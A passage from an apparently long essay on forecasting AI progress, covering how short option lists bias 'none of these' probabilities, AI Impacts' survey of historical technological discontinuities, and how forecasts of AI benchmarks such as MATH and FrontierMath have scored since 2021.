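| None of these | 2 | 20% | – | – |
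| Better training data | – | – | 1.5 | 12.5% |
| Small model with rule-based program | – | – | 1.5 | 12.5% |
| Anything else | – | – | 1 | 8% |

The last three rows together cover exactly what "none of these" covered before. They now total 33% instead of 20%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. The reverse happened in the car experiment, where removing three descriptions also removed most of their support.

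These effects can cost people money. Suleymanov cites a 1993 experiment in which many people would pay more for insurance covering hospitalisation for "any disease or accident" than for "any reason", even though the second policy covers everything in the first.

### The pull towards an equal split

Support theory allows people to have very different support for different options, but Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's judged probabilities drift towards an equal split over the categories they see. They propose that people start with an *ignorance prior*, which gives every category the same probability, and then adjust too little for what they know. This makes people's answers *partition dependent*, meaning that they change with how the possibilities are divided into categories.

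The wording of a question can determine how many categories people start from, even when it gives no list. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 study, gives the example of judging whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. A person might consider two cases, that Sunday is the hottest or that it isn't, and start from a probability of 1/2 for each. Or they might compare Sunday with each of the other six days and start from a probability of 1/7 that it is the hottest and 6/7 that it isn't.

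How does the pull affect "none of these"? That depends on how much it deserved in the first place. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judgment as a weighted mix of the support for an event and a prior belief that treats the events alike. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each gets half the weight. One forecaster believes that the residual should be 60% and another that it should be 5%. The longer lists below only divide the named pathways more finely, so neither forecaster has any reason to change their answer:

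| Named pathways shown | Equal share for each entry | Stated residual, if the belief is 60% | Stated residual, if the belief is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 27.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 10% | 35% | 7.5% |

Partition dependence leads people to underestimate the probability of "none of these" when it should be high and overestimate it when it should be low. If a forecast divides scaling into eight varieties, people also give "none of these" a lower probability, even if all eight are really the same idea.

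The tendency to split probability equally can't fully explain the car experiment. Each short tree had four branches, so an equal split would have given 25% to "all other problems". All three groups gave it less, although the answers on the full tree implied 44% or more. The tendency could have lowered their answers to 25% but no further, so something else must have lowered them too. Forgetting is the obvious candidate, given what Russo and Kolzow found.

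Professionals show partition dependence too. According to Suleymanov, researchers have found it in restaurant managers (in a 1988 study), lawyers, medical professionals, options traders, decision analysts and professional forecasters. The options traders' choices followed standard theory when they knew the probabilities, but became partition dependent when they didn't.

It would be convenient to measure how strong the pull is and subtract it. Suleymanov builds a model for doing this, in which a person's stated probabilities are a flattened version of their real beliefs, and a single number, λ, sets the flattening:

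stated probability of an option = (believed probability)^λ ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all the options shown

When λ is 1, the person reports their real beliefs, and when it is 0, they split the probability equally. Anyone who knew λ could recover the person's real beliefs from the stated probabilities. But when Suleymanov applied the model to data from an earlier experiment on coin flips, no single value of λ fitted all the ways of dividing up the outcomes. For some divisions, assuming no bias worked better. The model fitted well once λ could differ between divisions. A correction worked out for one list may therefore be wrong for another.

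### Examples that make a category seem less likely

Writing a few examples beside "none of these" can make people judge it less likely, even when a forecaster adds them to offset the probability that hidden categories lose to listed ones. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" to be less likely than death from "a disease". The two descriptions cover the same deaths, so support theory in its usual form implies that the first should seem at least as likely.

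As Hadjichristidis and colleagues explain, Sloman's group concluded that people interpret a category narrowly. When they read "a disease", they think of typical diseases. Named examples can replace those typical cases instead of adding to them, and if the examples are unusual and seem unlikely, the whole category seems unlikely too. Typical examples should make little difference, since people would have thought of them anyway. Unusual examples with a strong case behind them should make the category seem more likely. Sloman's experiments supported all of these predictions.

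Hadjichristidis and colleagues then asked whether the variety of the examples matters. In a pilot experiment, 86 Italians judged the probability of 12 events, such as a randomly chosen person taking a holiday in a European country. Some read similar examples ("Switzerland, Germany, Austria, or some other European country"), some read varied ones (with Portugal and Ireland in place of Switzerland and Germany), and the rest read none. The average judgment was highest with varied examples, lower with none, and lowest with similar ones. Over four experiments with 1,115 people in total, varied examples generally led to higher judgments than similar ones. The researchers suspect that varied examples bring more of the category to mind, although they also discuss simpler explanations.

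Forecasters could easily give "none of these, for example a computer made of living neurons" less probability than "none of these" alone, because they judge the example and forget the other possibilities. Several plausible and very different examples would probably raise their estimate. Neither wording gives them new evidence about how likely an unlisted development is.

### Basketball players and films

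Some forecasting questions allow a better method, which is to estimate how many options are missing and how strong they are. The staff of a forecasting class once practised by predicting which player in the NBA, the North American professional basketball league, would average the most points per game in one week of October. One of them gave five stars between 12% and 19% each and left 23% for everyone else. Neither the winner, Ja Morant, nor the runner-up was among the five.

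One bad result doesn't show that 23% was wrong, since events with a 23% chance happen almost a quarter of the time. The better argument comes from counting. The league has 30 teams, so even a list of each team's best player would have 25 more names on it. The forecaster redid the estimate in tiers, with rough guesses for how the tiers compare:

1. Each of the five stars has the same chance, p, so together they have 5p.
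2. Each of the other 25 teams' best players is a third as likely as a star. They add 25 × p/3, or about 8.3p, which brings the total to 13.3p.
3. Each team's second-best player is a quarter as likely as its best. This adds a quarter to the total and makes it about 16.7p.
4. If these 60 players were the only possible winners, 16.7p would equal 100%, and p would be 6%.

The five stars then have 30% between them, and everyone else has 70%. Including the remaining 390 or so players raises everyone else's share to about 74%.

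The guesses in steps 2 and 3 could be quite wrong, but results from the previous season support the same conclusion. In eight of 18 weeks (44%), the top scorer was not one of the six players with the highest scoring averages for the season. Those six were identified in hindsight, so a list made before the season would probably have missed more. A top player's weekly points also varied by about 30, while the winner's lead over second place in three weeks of January was 12, 2 and 1, so a lot of players could win in any given week.

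The original forecast also looks very much as if it was pulled towards an equal split. An equal share among its six entries was 16.7%, and every entry was within about six points of that.

The same forecaster then considered which film would earn the most in American cinemas on a weekend in November 2021, and came to the opposite conclusion. There were about ten films, but usually only one or two have a real chance of coming first. Most people in an online prediction thread expected *Eternals* to take around $25 million, *Clifford* $12 million, *Dune* $5 million, *No Time to Die* $4 million and the rest less. A film outside the top three could win only if these predictions were wrong by a factor of more than five, which seemed very unlikely. The forecaster thought all the films outside the top three together deserved perhaps 1%, or slightly more to allow for having misread the list.

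Both lists omitted most of the options, but the omitted basketball players were close to the stars, while the omitted films were far behind the leader. A forecaster who always assigns a 20% probability to "other" would be badly wrong about both.

### Applying this to AI

None of these experiments tested people who forecast AI. The experimenters also had a longer list to compare the short one with, which AI forecasters lack. Fischhoff and colleagues could calculate that "all other problems" should have been 46.8% because they had removed the missing branches themselves, but nobody can do the same calculation for the pathways to AGI.

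A few AI questions are more like the basketball one. A forecaster asked which company's model will have the highest ECI at the end of the year can list nearly every company with a chance, sort them into tiers and add up the ones outside the top few. A forecaster asked which new method will produce the next large advance can't make a nearly complete list. They can't do the tier calculation either, because they don't know how many methods are missing or how close those are to the ones on the list.

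The explanations for pruning bias probably apply to AI forecasts too. AI forecasters also depend on what comes to mind, and the pathways that laboratories and journalists discuss every week come to mind easily. Ambiguity may be worse for AI than for cars, since people who agree on what a battery is could still disagree about whether a small model attached to a rule-based program counts as "more working time". Expertise will presumably help somewhat, as it did for the mechanics. But AI researchers have no past arrivals of AGI to learn from, whereas the mechanics had spent years seeing cars fail for all kinds of reasons, including unusual ones.

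The car experiment suggests that forecasters should raise the residual, but it doesn't show by how much. The experimenters removed branches that deserved 38 to 53% of the probability, and an AI forecaster's list may be missing much more or much less than that. When a list covers nearly everything, people's tendency to split probability equally can make the residual too high. A forecaster therefore needs some outside reason to think the list is very incomplete, such as a record of how often earlier lists missed what happened, before treating a small residual as an error.

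The organisers of an AI forecast could run a version of the car experiment on their own forecasters. They could show half of them six known pathways and the other half only three of the six, give both groups a "none of these" option, and compare the probabilities the two groups assign to it. This would measure how well the forecasters allow for pathways that the organisers had hidden, but not how much probability belongs to pathways that the organisers hadn't thought of.

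## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

Forecasters can check a residual probability against the history of technology, where progress has sometimes jumped far from its trend line. The research group AI Impacts spent several years collecting cases to learn whether AI might suddenly leap ahead. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers subjects as different as pyramids, book production and computer chess.

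### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts calls a sudden advance on a metric a *discontinuity* and measures it by how many years early it arrived. The researchers divide the gain by the earlier yearly rate of progress, then subtract the years that had passed since the last record:

size of discontinuity = (new record − last record) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since last record

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the old trend it came, so a gain that would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five is a 95-year discontinuity. It ignores jumps of less than ten years, calls those of ten years or more "substantial", and calls those of 100 years or more "large".

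Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The first one, mercury, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin, or about four degrees above absolute zero. Between 1911 and 1986 physicists raised the record to 35 kelvin, at an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 they found a ceramic that works at 93 kelvin. The calculation in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* is:

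(93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

This assumes the earlier progress was linear. The record had also grown by about 2.9% a year on average, and at that rate the climb from 35 to 93 kelvin would take about 35 years. The jump is therefore only about 34 years on an exponential curve, and no longer counts as large.

The choice of curve matters even more for the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts it around 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend, using Royal Navy ships as a stand-in for ships in general. However, the growth of the Navy's ships had been closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a finite date. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

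Because of problems like this, a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend. AI Impacts calls the jumps that did "robust". An argon flash in 1943 was about 1,000 years ahead of the trend in the brightness of artificial light, but Grace doesn't count it as robust because the earlier data were so sparse.

### The results for 38 trends

AI Impacts completed 21 case studies, which included 38 trends:

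| | All substantial | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. Ten of these events produced the 14 jumps that were both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and the 93-kelvin superconductor. Grace warns that much of the data is unreliable, but would be surprised if more work added or removed more than three entries.

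The average trend had a large, robust discontinuity in about 0.1% of years. Forecasters usually follow more than one metric for more than one year, which raises their chance of seeing a jump. Someone who extrapolates 20 unrelated metrics for ten years has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one (200 metric-years at 0.1% each). AI metrics are closely related, since one new model can raise many scores together, so for them the chance of at least one jump would be lower and the chance of several at once would be higher.

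The 0.1% figure is rather uncertain. Some of the trends go back thousands of years, through long periods when very little changed, and most of the discontinuities came after 1800. The modern rate could be higher, or modern records could just be better. Grace found no obvious increase in the rate since 1800. Of the nine events since 1900 that caused robust discontinuities of any size, seven had happened by 1960.

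### A sample chosen for its jumps

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected around 90 suggestions of trends to study by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for steep graphs. It then favoured cases that looked likely to contain a jump and had data that were easy to find. The 32% of trends with a large, robust discontinuity is therefore at best a "loose upper bound", in AI Impacts' words, on the share among similar trends. The researchers also looked at only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps outside it, which is a smaller error in the other direction.

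AI Impacts also changed its view of the rate as it worked. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) described large jumps as extremely rare, with about five verified examples. Two years later Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. She had thought there were few good cases because they were hard to find, but the researchers later found many where they weren't particularly looking.

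An independent forecaster tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. After reading about each one, the forecaster judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably didn't. Twelve of the technologies, or 24% of the sample, seemed to have a "big" discontinuity, including aviation, radar and aluminium production.

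This figure is lower than AI Impacts' 32%, as expected if the 32% is an upper bound. But the two numbers aren't really comparable, because the forecaster relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and personal judgment and didn't calculate how many years ahead of trend each jump was. The forecaster guessed that about a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave four out of 50, or 8%.

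A member of the AI Impacts team checked this guess against the eight technologies that both investigations had covered. The forecaster had called seven of them plausibly big, and AI Impacts had found large, robust discontinuities in three. That is a little over a third, so the guess held up reasonably well, although eight cases are too few to establish much.

The two disagreed more over what counts as one trend. "Robotics" and "condoms" each counted as one entry in the Wikipedia sample, yet robotics contains dozens of separate technologies. A broad field has more chances to contain a jump, so fields should have a higher rate of jumps than individual trends. The forecaster checked the data and found big jumps in 24% of the broad entries and 24% of the narrow ones. But this compares about five cases with seven, so it is weak evidence that breadth makes no difference.

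The same problem affects any attempt to apply these rates to AI. The 24% might be a fair starting point for the claim that AI will have a big discontinuity at some point, since that claim covers a whole field over its whole history. In a later debate, the forecaster contrasted the 24% with someone else's estimate of 5%. The other person replied that the 5% was for a jump around the time AI reaches human level, and that a jump at one particular moment is much less likely than a jump at some point. This seems right, so both estimates could be correct.

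### Jumps on one metric and not on another

AI Impacts acknowledges that almost any advance is discontinuous on some metric, so it excludes three kinds of metric: those contrived to contain a jump, those with pointless details (such as the miles per dollar of one brand of scooter, rather than of transport in general), and those nobody is trying to improve (such as the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns).

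Whether a technology jumped ahead of its trend can depend on which of several sensible metrics the researcher chooses. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* reports that the first transatlantic telegraph cable was a 2,085-year discontinuity in the speed of sending 140 characters. But the cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were roughly 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but may have brought no progress in energy per dollar. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast.

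Critics have also made the opposite complaint, that with enough hindsight somebody can always find a measure on which a shocking event was smooth. A few specialists may have watched that measure rise gradually for years, but this didn't help everybody else. One critic asked whether progress in large ships had looked continuous to the Aztecs.

Both complaints are weaker against a forecaster who named a metric in advance, because nobody can later switch to one with a rougher or smoother trend. The forecaster only needs to know how often metrics of that sort jump. However, people affected by AI may care about something different from the metric.

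Some kinds of metric seem to jump more than others. AI Impacts separated "product features", such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, from measures closer to a technology's overall purpose or value. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 metrics averaged 0.7.

Differences in attention may partly explain why some metrics jump more than others. For decades, shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest passenger liner across the Atlantic, and the record rose in small steps. Airlines later seem to have cared less about the record, and it jumped more. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* treats this as weak support for the idea that neglected metrics jump more. If so, progress should be relatively smooth on the benchmarks that AI laboratories compete on, and the big jumps should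 come in abilities that hardly anyone is trying to improve or measure. Grace lists the effect of effort as a question for further study, so forecasters shouldn't rely much on this idea.

### Progress that starts from zero

AI Impacts measures a jump only if there are at least two earlier data points, because otherwise there is no rate to extend. This excludes the first appearance of anything. For example, the first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at the old rate. Every metric that starts at zero makes such a jump once, so AI Impacts considers these cases separately.

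This is sensible for measuring trends, but it excludes many of the developments that forecasters are most likely to leave off a list. In the Ledger example, AI forgery had no earlier series, so the forged accounts could not count as a discontinuity.

AI Impacts answers that an important new ability should also cause a jump in some broader metric that people were already improving. For example, an AI system with a new trait that revolutionised the economy would be far better than anything before it at turning resources into profit. By the same reasoning, convincing forgeries should show up in the total companies lose to fraud.

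That may well be true of the final effects, but it is less useful as a warning. Losses from fraud might not rise until a year or two after the forgeries begin, and the forecaster would need to already be tracking that series. AI Impacts also says it may not have looked properly at very broad metrics.

### Which jumps could people have foreseen?

Some of the largest jumps happened when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. Planes got faster in the years after the first flight in 1903, but they couldn't compete with ships for the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919 in a modified bomber. They averaged 106 knots, which was about four times the speed of the best liner and 351 years ahead of the earlier trend.

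The intercontinental missile followed a similar pattern in 1957. It coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so it must launch at around 7,000 knots or more to cross the Atlantic. The previous record for carrying a weapon across was 288 knots. Rockets therefore had no effect on the record for years, and the first one able to cross had to beat it by an enormous margin. Grace thinks someone who compared the trends for rockets and planes could plausibly have predicted this.

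A forecaster who plotted only ships in 1910, or only planes in 1950, would have left out the technology that produced the jump, and the result would have fallen outside the forecast range. Widening the range would have helped little, because no reasonable range around the ship trend reaches 106 knots. It would have been better to plot a second line for any rival technology that was improving faster, even if it couldn't yet do the same job.

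By a rough count, half of the ten largest robust jumps came from new kinds of technology: the first telegraph cable, the plane, the missile, the nuclear weapon and the ceramic superconductor. Most of the others were larger versions of familiar things. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of the longest suspension bridge. The record had risen by 3.8 metres a year for a century when the George Washington Bridge beat it by more than 500 metres in 1931. Forecasters could have allowed for a longer bridge by using a much wider range, without adding a new pathway.

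There was a little warning before superconductors jumped 140 years ahead of their trend in 1987. A theory that won the Nobel Prize in 1972 seemed to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, a material from an unexpected class of ceramics superconducted at 35 kelvin, which was only 26 years ahead of the trend but above the supposed limit. The material behind the 1987 jump was a similar ceramic. Someone who had noticed the new class in 1986 would have had a good reason to raise the residual probability, even though 35 kelvin was still fairly close to the trend.

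All of these comparisons set an advance against an extrapolated trend line. They show how often the line would have misled someone, so they correspond roughly to cases where an outcome falls outside a forecast's interval. They don't measure how often forecasters' lists included the developments that occurred.

### After a jump

Grace found relatively sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. After the 1987 superconductor, for instance, progress sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace describes the overlap as a quick observation that somebody should check. But if it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should also expect a *trend break* (a lasting change in slope) and stop using the old rate.

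Three striking exceptions may have had more to do with someone's willingness to pay for an extreme object than with a new ability to make one. The *Great Eastern* was apparently the largest ship on many measures for about 40 years, but it never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. After the great pyramids, nearly four thousand years passed before anyone built something taller. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was around one mile, but its shells were small and it could hit only city-sized targets. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time and that nobody had thought it worth building.

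### Applying the rates to AI

AI Impacts examined only two AI trends, and neither had a substantial discontinuity. The rating of the best chess program stayed close to its trend from 1984 to 2018. The 2008 rating was about four years ahead, which stood out because the rest of the trend was so smooth. AlexNet, a neural network that made a major advance in labelling images in 2012, was also only a few years ahead, but AI Impacts had just two years of earlier competition results from which to estimate that trend.

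Ten years is also a very demanding threshold in a field that moves as fast as AI. A quantity that doubles every year would have to grow more than a thousandfold at once to produce a ten-year discontinuity. On many benchmarks, a ten-year jump is impossible because scores have a maximum. Suppose the best Ledger score has been rising by five points a year and is now 48. To be ten years ahead of the trend next year, a system would have to gain 55 points and score 103 out of 100. A forecaster's ranges could therefore fail repeatedly without any discontinuity of the kind that AI Impacts counts.

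In AI, whether a system jumped ahead of its trend can depend on the metric. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The largest language model before it, released only months earlier, had 17 billion. GPT-3's size was arguably ahead of the trend, but its accuracy at predicting text seems to have stayed on a curve that researchers already knew, in which larger models do better by a predictable amount.

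People who consider GPT-3 continuous with earlier progress say that OpenAI moved further along the known curve by spending more, which raises the question of whether spending can jump. One of them considered an extreme hypothetical, a secret government project that had run for five years. It might cost $1 trillion, or 10,000 times the roughly $100 million that the leading AI projects of the time cost. But the computation behind the largest systems was growing so quickly that the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. Others replied that several historical discontinuities came from sudden spending. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

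An AI jump could also come from an idea. Some people think general intelligence depends on one fairly simple algorithm, and that finding it will bring an enormous advance in a single step. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused discontinuities. Nobody has shown that intelligence is unusually simple compared with those inventions.

Discoveries in basic science are a rough comparison for breakthroughs in AI. Grace looked over a list of major discoveries and thought that about 70 from the twentieth century were of similar standing to the one behind the 1987 superconductor. Only that discovery and nuclear fission led to any of her ten jumps. Penicillin was on the same list, and AI Impacts found no discontinuity from it. Grace didn't search for a jump after each of the others, so the share that led to jumps is probably higher than two in 70. Still,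 if breakthroughs in AI are similar, most of them will leave the measured trends roughly unchanged, and a forecaster who watches only those trends won't notice that a new pathway has opened.

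## How AI forecasts made since 2021 have scored

AI Impacts compared each historical jump with a fixed trend line, but human forecasters can adjust an extrapolation when they know something it leaves out. Since 2021, enough of them have published numerical forecasts about AI for others to check their accuracy.

### Two early contests

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. Two of them, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH consists of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score any system would have on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

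The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the result was 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU they estimated 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, places both results in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. They did better on the other two benchmarks. Scores rose somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark, and somewhat more slowly on a test of whether systems can recognise pictures altered to fool them.

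The MATH error was large partly because of when the question closed. A new model called Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% that same day. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasters' prediction would have been a few points too high.

Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a looser limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range. He didn't think it would have done the same for the MATH result. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, for a MATH forecast without that limit. Minerva's June 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's distribution for 2026.

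The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, brought together 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by 2025. These are the average probabilities the two groups had given to what AI systems went on to achieve:

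| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Giving 43.5% to something that happened is excusable. The superforecasters' numbers are harder to excuse, since they gave low probabilities to four events that all occurred. But the superforecasters don't seem to underrate technology in general. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen, which cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

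Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the extended trend. This comparison covers all 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, so it is only weak evidence that trend extrapolation works best for AI.

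### Second attempts

After the surprise of June 2022, Steinhardt registered forecasts for the following year. The best MATH result by June 2023 was 69.6%, which was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at his 66th. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that Hypermind's forecasters also had the MATH result within their range but missed badly on MMLU for a second time. On the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the middle half of the crowd's distribution ran from 70.7% to 79.5%, so the crowd was slightly too high. One large surprise seems to have removed most of the bias on MATH, at least among people who were paying attention.

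Steinhardt had also written down why he expected MATH scores to rise, so readers can check his reasoning as well as his number. The new record came from a version of GPT-4 that researchers had trained further on mathematics. He had expected a larger model to help, and it presumably did. He had forgotten that larger models usually learn from more data, and that the next record-holder might train on less specialised mathematics than Minerva had. He had listed improvements in step-by-step reasoning, but was mostly thinking of better ways to use a finished model. He guesses that about eight points came from training the model on its own step-by-step solutions. His forecast would have earned nearly full marks, although he had only partly anticipated this source of the gain. Steinhardt takes this as a reminder to leave room for "other" options.

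By 2025 a much larger group was forecasting. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of that year:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
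| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some of the starting values were already out of date. OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the top scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench and 24% on FrontierMath, and many respondents knew this when they answered. Respondents still forecast most of the benchmarks well, but they overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern.

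The revenue forecasts were the least accurate. The figure of $4.7 billion came from August 2024 data, and the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple. It grew almost fivefold, so even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the outcome. Yet half of the respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

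### FrontierMath and the forecasts for 2026

FrontierMath is a good test case because so many people have forecast it. Its several hundred original problems typically take a specialist hours, and some take days. In early 2025, a small crowd on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 65.7%, with a middle half from 52% to 78.5%. This was much too optimistic, since the result was below 52%. A later Metaculus estimate of 42.4% was close to the result.

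Forecasters then became too pessimistic. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, asks 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations for forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a central forecast of 90% or more.

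Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted that the best score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most panellists. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Those two scores may not be strictly comparable. The original benchmark had 300 problems in its first three tiers and 50 harder ones in a fourth, and the title of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that this version has been replaced. The experts' 23% refers only to the first three tiers. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* explains that Epoch AI corrects faulty answer keys as it finds them. Corrections can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't changed, so some of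 the climb to 94% may come from changes to the benchmark. Todd's forecast was too low in any case, because the 40.7% that Epoch AI recorded for the end of 2025 passed it a year early.

Traders on a small play-money market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, did better. In July 2025 they thought 2026 was the most likely year and gave it a 41% chance. Epoch AI's analysis of the problems also gave some reason to expect higher scores. Models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once, so a more reliable model could score well without solving any new ones.

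Todd gives two reasons for his error. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older rate, so he often forecast something in between, but the faster rate continued. He also misread low scores. On the kind of curve that benchmark scores tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise as a gain of two points will expect the same progress from 10% to reach only 12%.

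The record on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, looks similar but is based on very few problems. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best score on its hard section to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. It solved five of the 15 problems, while a score of 14% would have meant about two. According to a comment under the post, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem and together had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total.

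Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. He had forecast 23% for the end of 2026. On a set of 15 problems, 53% would be eight. The site regularly replaces its problems, so the two reported figures may come from different sets. Both are well above his forecast and the experts'.

Forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026 can't be scored yet. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of December. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3, when the record stood at 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* points out that this was close to the medians with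 more than seven months to go. The forecasts will probably turn out too low, though that result was still below the experts' median. For the 50% horizon, *Hurtling through 2026*, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, says that its author's mid-January forecast for the whole year already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

### The surprise in mathematics

In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. It asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

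In August and September 2025, LEAP asked more broadly whether AI would solve such a problem or substantially assist in solving it. *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027.

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Todd wrote in late October that AI "seems to have" solved it, but that formal validation was still missing and could take several years. He added that AI had by then solved hundreds of less famous open problems. Even if the Navier–Stokes proof fails, progress in mathematics was probably faster than most forecasters thought likely.

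If the proof holds, it came about 28 years before the researchers' median date. That gap isn't necessarily a large forecasting error, because a median doesn't show how uncertain someone was. A researcher whose median was 2054 might still have given a 5 or 10% chance of a solution by 2026.

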